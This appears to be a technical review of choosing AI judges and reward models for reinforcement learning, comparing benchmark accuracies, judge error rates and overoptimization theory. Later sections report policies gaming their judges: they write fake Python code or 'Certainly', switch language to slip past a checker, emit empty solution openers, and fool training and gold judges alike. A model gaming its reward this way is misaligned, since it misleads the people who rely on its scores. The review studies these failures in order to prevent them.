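When two judges are tested on the same pairs, it is better to compare them on the pairs that only one of them got right, because overlapping intervals don't settle which judge is better. SpatialReward's lead of 1.1 points amounts to about 14 more pairs judged correctly. If exactly one judge was right on d pairs, chance alone would produce a difference with a standard deviation of about √d, so a lead of 14 is significant at the 5% level only if d is about 50 or less. The true d is probably much larger, because each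 judge made around 250 errors and the two work very differently. If their errors were unrelated, d would be about 400. The two judges are best treated as equally accurate on this benchmark.

Hu and colleagues run a judge twice on each pair, swapping the order of the outputs. This reduces the effect of a preference for whichever output comes first, but it adds no new pairs, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

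### The same judge with different scores

A judge's score also depends on how the testers run it. Long and colleagues had judges score the editing pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2 one image at a time, whereas Hu and colleagues showed general-purpose models both edits together:

| Judge | EditReward-Bench, overall quality | Multimodal RewardBench 2, one at a time | Multimodal RewardBench 2, side by side |
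|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.2% | 41.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 53.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.2% | 53.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 61.9% | 73.8% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 76.9% | 62.1% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | not reported | 74.9% |
| EditReward | 79.2% | 65.7% | not reported |
| SpatialReward | 80.3% | 66.1% | not reported |

GPT-5 scored 12 points higher when it compared image edits side by side than when it scored them one at a time, though the prompts also differed and ties probably explain part of the gap. Long and colleagues conclude that SpatialReward beats the proprietary models, which is true when every judge scores one image at a time. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 does better than SpatialReward when it compares edits side by side. A designer should use the benchmark scores for the format in which the judge will run during training.

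Gemini 3 Pro led all four tasks in the January 2026 version of Multimodal RewardBench 2, averaging 76.3% to GPT-5's 72.2%. Its lead on editing was only 1.1 points. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 64.6%. These results predate the frontier models of late 2026, so they probably understate the performance of the best judges now available. They are more useful for choosing a small open judge, since many published training runs still use models of this size.

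Hu and colleagues also measured how much easier it is to compare outputs from different models than outputs from the same one. These are the results for editing:

| Judge | Edits by different models | Edits by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 76.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.5% | 64.5% |

GRPO compares only outputs from the same policy, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. Gemini 3 Pro loses its lead there, and Gemini-2.5-Pro drops by almost ten points. For images generated from text, Qwen3-VL-32B falls from 71.0% to 59.1%. EditReward-Bench also mixes outputs from different systems, so its scores may also overstate accuracy on same-policy outputs.

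An average score can also hide a weakness in one kind of task. When EditScore-7B scored each edit once, it ranked 74.0% of pairs correctly for adding, removing or replacing objects, but only 52.9% for the most advanced group, which includes portrait retouching, text changes and combined edits. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports a similar spread for image generation. Judges agreed with people on 47% to 66% of pairs from one source of prompts, while the best judges reached 78.5% on another.

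### Policies trained with different judges

Benchmark scores are useful for choosing a reward only if higher-scoring judges train better policies. Hu and colleagues tested an easier question, whether higher-scoring judges pick better outputs. A model produced eight outputs for each prompt, and a judge picked the best one through a knockout tournament. They used seven judges, four tasks and two models per task. When GPT-5 was the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of visual reasoning problems rose from 32% to 45%. Judges with higher benchmark scores generally picked better outputs, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and model.

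Seven judges give only a rough estimate of a correlation. A correlation of 0.8 from seven points has a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.97, although the agreement across all eight combinations helps. The bigger limitation is that picking an output doesn't change the model that produced it, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly. The policy can therefore find errors in the judge's scoring that rarely appear among eight ordinary outputs. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for picking among outputs, but not necessarily for reinforcement learning, where its scores also need enough variance.

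Luo and colleagues ran the more direct test. They trained OmniGen2 with several judges and kept the rest of the training the same. GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench are sets of editing tasks, and the scores on them measure the trained policies:

| Reward | Judge's accuracy on EditReward-Bench | Policy on GEdit-Bench (0–10) | Policy on ImgEdit-Bench (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained OmniGen2) | – | 6.28 | 3.40 |
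| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 6.22 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| EditScore-7B, average of four | 72.7% | 6.68 | 3.63 |
| EditScore-8B, average of four | 69.0% with one score | 6.89 | 3.62 |

On GEdit-Bench, a judge's accuracy broadly predicts how much it improves the policy. The weakest judge made the policy slightly worse, Qwen2.5-VL-72B helped a little, and the judges with accuracies around 70% helped most. Accuracy doesn't predict the order among the better judges, since the policy trained with GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than the one trained with EditScore-7B.

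Luo and colleagues give a margin of error of about ±0.17 for another pair of policies. If the same margin applies here, the gap of 0.31 between GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B is large enough to conclude that GPT-4.1 is the better reward. The gap of 0.16 between EditScore-8B and GPT-4.1 is within that margin, as is the gain of 0.14 over the untrained model from using Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the reward.

On ImgEdit-Bench, training with Qwen2.5-VL-72B raised the policy's score from 3.40 to 3.60, and training with EditScore-8B raised it to 3.62. Luo and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen2.5-VL-72B fails to provide meaningful guidance is stronger than these results support.

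Long and colleagues compared two judges in a separate set of runs, also with OmniGen2:

| Reward | Judge's accuracy on EditReward-Bench | Policy on GEdit-Bench | Policy on ImgEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained OmniGen2) | – | 6.42 | 3.44 |
| EditReward | 79.2% | 7.19 | 3.63 |
| SpatialReward | 80.3% | 7.32 | 3.72 |

Both judges improved the policy by much more than 0.17. The 0.13 difference between them is too small to show which is better without repeated runs.

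A fair comparison of judges across the two tables would require training one policy with each judge in the same setup. Long and colleagues instead combine the tables when they describe SpatialReward's gain of 0.90 as double GPT-4.1's gain of 0.45. They followed the configuration of Luo and colleagues, but the same untrained model scored 6.28 in one set of runs and 6.42 in the other, so the measurements differed in some way. Details of training can also matter as much as the judge. When Luo and colleagues kept EditScore-7B as the judge and switched to a newer version of the training algorithm, the policy's score rose from 6.68 to 7.21. That 0.53 increase is larger than the 0.43 gap between the policies trained with SpatialReward and EditScore-8B in the two papers.

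The gain also depends heavily on the starting policy. SpatialReward raised OmniGen2's score by 0.90, but it raised the score of UniRef-Image-Edit, a stronger editor, by only 0.10, from 7.46 to 7.56. A stronger policy has less room to improve, and its mistakes may be harder for the judge to detect. SpatialReward's accuracy on EditReward-Bench is the same in both cases, so a designer can't use it to predict how large the gain will be.

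### When another AI judge does the grading

GPT-4.1 graded the policies in both sets of runs. The grading is therefore partly circular, because a policy can raise its grade by producing patterns that GPT-4.1 tends to score highly instead of making better edits.

The problem is clearest for EditScore, because Luo and colleagues trained it on GPT-4.1's scores. If GPT-4.1 tends to overlook small changes to a face, EditScore is likely to learn to overlook them too. The policy then isn't penalized for these changes during training, and GPT-4.1 doesn't lower its grade for them afterwards. SpatialReward learned mainly from GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, so it is less directly exposed to GPT-4.1's mistakes. But these models may miss some of the same errors, and both judges use almost the same sub-scores as the grader.

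One result seems to count against circularity, but less noisy rewards could also explain it. GPT-4.1 gave a grade of 6.73 to the policy trained on its own scores and 6.89 to the policy trained on EditScore-8B's. If the grade measured only agreement with GPT-4.1, training on GPT-4.1's scores should have produced the higher grade. But EditScore's rewards were averages of four scores, and a less noisy copy of GPT-4.1's preferences could train a policy to a higher grade than GPT-4.1's own scores do.

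GPT-4.1 is also less accurate than the judges it helps to compare. Averaging over hundreds of edits largely cancels its random errors but not its consistent ones. It is weakest at judging preservation, so it is a poor check on a policy that changes things it shouldn't. The policy trained with EditReward had this fault, and GPT-4.1 still gave it a score of 7.19.

Luo and colleagues also used measures that don't depend on GPT-4.1. On EmuEdit, another set of editing tasks, they compared image features to see how much of the source picture each policy kept. One such measure rose from 0.822 before training to 0.870 after training with EditScore-7B and 0.843 after training with GPT-4.1. The match between the edited image and a caption of the desired result barely changed, from 0.309 before training to 0.310–0.312 after training with these judges. These results support the claim that training improved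 preservation, but they don't show that the policies became better at carrying out instructions. A policy can also raise the preservation measures by editing less.

The same problem occurs with text. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled both the training judges and the stronger judge used as the gold standard. These answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test, and someone who saw only that win rate would have thought the writing was excellent.

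Hu and colleagues sensibly leave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 out of their selection experiment, because the tasks often use these models as graders. A grader from another developer with a different prompt is better still, but it may share the same mistakes. Before relying on a gain, a designer should have people compare edits by the old and new policies without knowing which is which. With 300 comparisons, the margin of error for the new policy's win rate is nearly six percentage points, so a 60% win rate would show a real improvement but 53% wouldn't.

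### Evidence from text judges

On text tasks, a designer can often check a trained policy against reference answers, which avoids circular grading. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics questions with a rule-based checker and four language-model judges. They then tested it on three other sets of mathematics problems. These are the judges' accuracies on VerifyBench and, in the last column, the results as Gupta and Joshi summarise them:

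| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | Better |

Gupta and Joshi state as a rule that judges at or below 81% accuracy harmed the policy and judges at or above 92% improved it. The rule is based on four judges and one small policy. No judge had an accuracy between 81.1% and 92.0%, so the turning point for this policy could be anywhere in that range, and it could be different for another policy.

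The figures also don't apply to other kinds of benchmarks. VerifyBench tests whether a judge can tell if a response matches a reference answer, which is much easier than ranking two edits. No editing judge in the tables above reaches 81%, yet several of them improved OmniGen2.

Even in mathematics, average accuracy doesn't explain the harm. With an accuracy of 81.1% on VerifyBench, Qwen3-1.7B still strongly favours correct answers. Half of the benchmark's responses are correct, so its acceptance rate is 62 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Yan and colleagues blame bias in the rewards. One likely form of bias is that the judge accepted certain kinds of wrong answer and the policy learned to produce them.

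A large gain in benchmark accuracy can also bring only a small gain when the judge is used as a reward. Chen and colleagues built xVerify, a family of models trained to compare a response with a reference answer. On VerifyBench, these models score between 82.5% and 92.0%, while the rule-based checker Math-Verify scores 67.0%. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify beat Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when each was used as a reward.

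Two things probably explain this. First, Math-Verify does badly on VerifyBench mainly because half of the test consists of multiple-choice and text answers, on which it is close to chance. On numerical answers, which are common in mathematics training, it scores 85.6%. Second, Math-Verify can reject a correct answer because it can't find the answer in the response. The policy learned to mark its final answer in a format Math-Verify can read, so these rejections, which lowered the checker's score on a fixed set of responses, became less common during training.

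Viswanathan and colleagues built a checklist judge that trained better policies than reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench. The benchmark may have tested the wrong skill for this judge. It tests general preferences between answers from many models, while a checklist covers what a particular prompt asks for.

Scores on one text benchmark don't reliably predict scores on another. Yan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of correct and wrong responses from VerifyBench, without giving them the reference answers. A general reward model that scored 93.3% on RewardBench picked the correct response in 63.5% of the pairs. A reward model specialised in one domain scored 82.1% on RewardBench and 78.0% on VerifyBench. Someone choosing between these two for a reasoning task by their RewardBench scores would have picked the model that did worse on VerifyBench.

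Razin and colleagues show how this can happen even when the task stays the same. They trained reward models on different mixtures of outputs from the policy and from other models, then measured their accuracy on both kinds:

| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on other models' outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Half from the policy | 75.8% | 64.0% |
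| All from other models | 76.2% | 58.7% |

The middle column resembles a public benchmark, but the policy's training depends on the right-hand column. The reward model with the best score in the middle column was the worst at ranking the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

One experiment compared four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking could have been right for every policy.

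### Choosing a judge with a benchmark

Benchmarks are most reliable for ruling judges out. A judge that scores close to chance on the relevant kind of task, once ties are accounted for, is unlikely to guide a policy well. In the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, HPSv2 scored 54.7% and UnifiedReward 59.8%. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, training FLUX.1-dev with these two judges led to oversaturated and unnaturally dark images. Hu and colleagues suggest that older reward models do badly because they were trained on images from earlier generators, so a judge that scored well when it was new may no longer be good enough.

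A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a policy trained with the judge will improve, because a benchmark contains only outputs collected in advance. A consistent bias may hardly affect the judge's average score but still give the policy an easy way to raise its reward. On the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 70.2%. But in pairs where only one response included images, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred the response with images and 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only response. A policy trained with this judge could raise its reward by adding images, whether or not they helped.

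A designer can therefore use benchmarks to shortlist every judge within about five points of the leader. The next step is to test these judges on pairs of outputs from the starting policy, using exactly the setup they will have in training. With 400 pairs from different prompts, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about four points. That is small enough to reject a judge that did well only because the benchmark compared strong systems with weak ones. If two judges still look equally good, it is better to do a short training run with each, from the same starting policy, and have people compare the results than to use another benchmark.

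## Estimating how much judge error training can bear

A designer who has tested a judge on the policy's own outputs knows roughly how often it is wrong, and must decide whether that is too often. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived an answer for judges that accept or reject each output. It depends mainly on Youden's index, J, the share of correct outputs the judge accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong outputs more often has a negative J.

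### From error rates to advantages

The derivation assumes a large group. It also assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is correct, so the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer to a given question.

Let T be the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, F the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and p the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong.

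1. The mean reward is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts: q = (1 − p)T + pF, which equals T − pJ.
2. Every reward is 1 or 0, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
3. A correct output earns T on average, so its expected advantage is (T − q)/σ. A wrong output earns F on average, so its expected advantage is (F − q)/σ.
4. The gap between the two is (T − F)/σ, or J/σ.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and half the policy's answers are wrong. Then J is 0.6, q is 0.6 and σ is about 0.49, so the gap is about 1.22. With a perfect judge, σ is 0.5 and the gap is 2. In groups of eight, the gaps are slightly smaller (about 1.13 and 1.86), but the ratio between them is the same.

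Rad and colleagues then work out how fast the share of wrong outputs changes. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct output and one kind of wrong output, the rate of change is

−η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction of training. Wrong outputs become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy only drifts at random.

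This explains how a policy can learn even when most of its rewarded answers are wrong. The language-model verifier measured on MATH-500 (33.6% false positives, 16.2% false negatives) has a J of about 0.50. If the policy solves 20% of problems, the gap is about 1.0, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. The policy still moves toward correct answers, but more slowly.

Comparing J values can also settle some choices between judges. Showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning behind an answer cut its J from about 0.19 to 0.08, which made it a worse judge for training.

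For graded scores, the gap is the average score of good outputs minus that of bad outputs, divided by the standard deviation. If good edits average 16 points, bad edits average 12 and the standard deviation is 4, the gap is 1.

Measuring J takes a few hundred labels. If a judge accepts 90% of 200 outputs that people labeled correct and 30% of 200 that they labeled wrong, its measured J is 0.6, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. That sample is large enough to rule out a J of zero for this judge, but not for one with a measured J of 0.05.

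### Training with known error rates

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with groups of eight and no KL penalty:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
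| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training changed direction where the theory predicts. A judge only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed almost all of the policy's ability.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula explains this for a policy that is usually wrong, because accepting 70% of its wrong answers makes the rewards vary much more than rejecting 70% of its correct ones, and a larger σ shrinks the gap. For groups of eight and a policy that solves 12.8% of problems, assuming all are equally hard, the expected gap is about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. For a policy that solves 87.2%, the two figures swap.

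Rad and colleagues instead link the result to their formula for the end of training. But that formula implies the opposite, because under it wrong answers disappear faster when the judge makes no false negatives. The formula also applies only when nearly all answers are correct, and this policy was never close to that.

### Errors that affect a whole group

A judge's errors on different answers to one question may be related. For example, a wrong reference answer can reverse the verdict on every answer. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by reversing the rewards for all answers to randomly chosen mathematics questions. It used proximal policy optimization without a KL penalty.

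With correct rewards, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% on MATH-500. It still reached 72.02% when the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% with rewards reversed on only 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

Qwen's tolerance may have little to do with the judge. When Lv and colleagues rewarded it for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking the answer, it peaked at 70.21%. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Of the 46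 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, so the published results probably overstate how much error other policies can bear.

Errors from learned judges also harmed policies more. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended questions with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by only 4 percentage points (wins minus losses), but beat the one trained with the 65% model by 25 points. The least accurate model's scores were also the most tightly clustered, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

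Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared errors that affect a whole group with errors in single outputs. They trained two models to write short Python programs, 16 per problem, and rewarded each program for the share of its unit tests that it passed. These are the best scores on 90 held-out problems when 10% of the results were wrong:

| What the trainer reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
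|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for a single program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors in single programs or single test results lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors across a whole group lowered them by 0.5 to 1.4. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain. Lv and colleagues had expected the reverse, and flipped the rewards for all outputs to a question because they thought flipping single outputs would only slow training.

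Reversing a whole group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability e, the expected advantage is

(1 − e)A − eA = (1 − 2e)A

so the average update keeps its direction as long as e is below one half. Errors in single outputs also change the order within the group, and can create differences where there are none. If all 16 programs are correct, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards and causes no update. But if each program has a 10% chance of a reversed reward, about 81% of such groups will contain at least one error, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into a full-sized update.

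Qwen3 8B tolerated even more errors across whole groups. Late in training, it scored within one point of the error-free run with up to 20% of groups reversed, and two points below it with 30%. But at 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the real loss could be larger. Its best score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%.

Two judges with the same J can therefore train policies differently. Random variation between calls is likely to do more harm than an equal rate of errors that affect whole groups, but averaging repeated scores can reduce that variation.

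### How a delay becomes a loss

According to Rad and colleagues, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, provided that J is positive. This can't be confirmed from their runs, because all of them stopped after 1,410 steps, when those with random errors were still behind.

If the training budget is fixed, the delay lowers the policy's final accuracy. By the equation for the rate of change, a policy that starts with half its answers wrong needs about 1.7 times as many updates to reach 90% correct with the judge whose J is 0.6 as it would with a perfect judge. If training stops when the policy would have reached 90% with a perfect judge, it is at about 81% with this one.

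With a KL penalty, even unlimited training may not close the difference. The penalty's pull towards the reference model grows with distance. A judge with a lower J pushes less strongly, so the two forces balance earlier. In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, training settles where

β × [ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] = η × (J/σ) × p(1 − p)

where β is the weight of the penalty and p₀ is the reference model's share of wrong outputs. If p₀ is 0.5 and η is ten times β, a perfect judge takes the policy to about 93% correct, and the judge with a J of 0.6 takes it to about 86%. A smaller β would raise both figures, but would also leave the policy freer to exploit the judge's mistakes.

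*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also finds that random errors worsen the final policy when the penalty is fixed. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the paper's experiments, depending mostly on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but didn't clip the updates. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points, so part of the drop may come from the training setup.

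### Errors that the policy can trigger

The theory stops working when the policy can influence which errors the judge makes. If a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to write that word. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared such errors with random ones. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, so that a program could always compute the correct answer, and then built errors into the checker:

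| The checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B: correct answers | OLMo3-7B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

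Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 3.4 points, while accepting only the wrong answers that contained "python" lowered it by 85 points. Repeated runs and a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

The "python" policy learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up result, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. The "Certainly" policy put the word at the start and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, so its accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

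An invented example shows why a low error rate gives no warning. Suppose that a policy writes 1,000 answers before training:

| Type of answer | Number | Correct | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 950 | 200 | 200 |
| Text that looks like Python | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The judge accepts 50 of the 800 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 6.25%, and rejects no correct ones. Its J is 0.94, which would make it an excellent judge if its errors were random. But the policy can't reliably answer correctly. Attempting the arithmetic is rewarded about 21% of the time, while writing fake code is rewarded every time. If one large group contained all these answers, fake code would have an advantage of +1.73, and ordinary arithmetic would average −0.09.

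Training therefore makes the policy produce more fake code, which the judge often wrongly accepts, so the false-positive rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed. If 90% of the answers were fake code and the success rate for ordinary arithmetic stayed the same, the judge would accept about 92% of wrong answers and J would be about 0.08.

A judge with a lower initial error rate can even produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value with one that accepted them only on one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but produced a worse policy, especially for OLMo3-7B. This was probably because it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

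When the errors are false negatives, however, a policy can learn even if J starts close to zero. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers and its J was close to zero. Both policies still learned the arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B got past the language detector by repeating English words.

A trigger may also have to work reliably for policies to keep exploiting it. When the checker accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting it and training was almost normal. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't completely collapse.

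Exploitable errors probably also explain some failures with real judges. Qwen3-1.7B had a J of 0.62 on VerifyBench, yet the policy trained with it got worse. Plesner and colleagues used language models as judges to predict whether programs would pass their tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy reached 0.871. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, so false positives are the likelier cause of the smaller judge's failure, though there was only one run with each judge.

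A low or negative J on the policy's own outputs is therefore a good reason to reject a judge, unless the policy can easily avoid the judge's errors. Before approving a judge with a high J, the designer also has to know whether its false positives share a pattern that the policy can produce.

### Scaling laws for optimising a learned reward

Before reinforcement learning with AI judges became common, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold measure, trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

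The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score roughly followed

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where α measures the initial gain and β how quickly the reward model's errors wear it away. This β isn't the weight of the KL penalty. For picking the best of n outputs, without any training, the formula was d × (α − βd).

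The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, and the gain is gone by about 148. If β is 0.3 instead, the peak moves to about 106. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train on them for longer before the gold score fell.

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula also fitted results from methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

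The formula describes a curve but can't predict it for a new judge, because estimating α and β requires runs with a gold measure. The gold measure in the original experiments was itself a reward model, so they couldn't include errors that both models shared. A designer can still use the main finding that a rising reward doesn't show where the gold score peaks.

### When a small error protects the policy

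Several theorems give conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward still improves the true objective. Each depends on an assumption about where the reward's errors are or how far the policy moves.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but how low depends on the data used to measure the error. For any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a policy to score well and still do badly on the true objective. KL penalties don't remove this problem in general.

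Suppose quality and scores both run from 0 to 1, and the judge's average error on the test data is 0.001. The judge could be off by 0.001 on every output, which is harmless. It could also be right on 99.9% of outputs and give a perfect score to the remaining 0.1%, all of them worthless, and a policy could learn to produce only those. If every possible output made up at least a share m of the test data, no single error could exceed 0.001/m. But a language model has so many possible outputs that m is practically zero, so this bound gives no useful limit on the error.

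**High correlation.** In *Correlated Proxies*, also from 2024, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan assume that the judge's scores have a correlation of r with true quality on the starting policy's outputs. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [judge's gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where both gains are in standard deviations and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average squared change in an output's probability, relative to its original probability.

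Suppose the new policy produces only the 10% of outputs that the judge scores highest. Then χ² is 9 and, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the judge's score rises by about 1.75 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of about 0.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.6, the lower bound is negative, so quality could fall. It might well rise, since a gain of about 1.05 would be typical if quality and scores were jointly normal, but the correlation alone can't guarantee it. The guarantee also weakens as the policy moves further from its starting point, even if the initial correlation was high.

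Errors are light-tailed if very large ones are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they are less rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied both cases in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), for a policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high quality, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a very high reward with very little KL divergence while its true quality hardly changes.

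For example, suppose that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. A policy that raises their frequency to one in 1,000 increases its average reward by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence is only about 0.01. The KL penalty can prevent this only if its weight is so high that it also prevents useful learning. But when the three researchers measured real reward models, the tails looked light.

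A judge with a fixed scale can't have heavy-tailed errors, since no error on a 0–25 scale can exceed 25. But the favourable result also requires the errors to be independent of quality, so a fixed scale alone doesn't make a judge safe. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, no reward was wrong by more than 1, but errors occurred only on wrong answers that contained a particular word. After training on these rewards, the policy gave almost no correct answers.

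## Finding wrong answers the judge accepts before training

A policy can learn to trigger some of the judge's false positives, so before training, a designer needs to find the wrong answers that the judge accepts and estimate which of them the policy will exploit.

### Judges that accept empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them even though it was given the reference answer to every question.

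They then tested a range of judges on ten answers that contain no attempt at a solution, such as a blank space, a single punctuation mark or a generic opening phrase. Each judge saw these answers paired with questions from five datasets. The table compares the results with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench:

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one dataset |
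|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained for verification) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The judges' accuracies are within seven points of each other, but their average false-positive rates range from 1.1% to 80.6%. VerifyBench consists of real attempts at its questions, so a judge can score well on it and still accept empty answers.

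The rates also depend heavily on the judge's prompt. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 78.7% of the empty answers when its prompt included the question and 2.8% when it didn't. A judge that sees the question may solve it and approve the response because its own solution matches the reference. On open-ended questions, leaving out the question lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

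This probably explains much of an apparent conflict between two studies. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 kinds of degenerate answer and found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% on average. The study's prompt for general-purpose models left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

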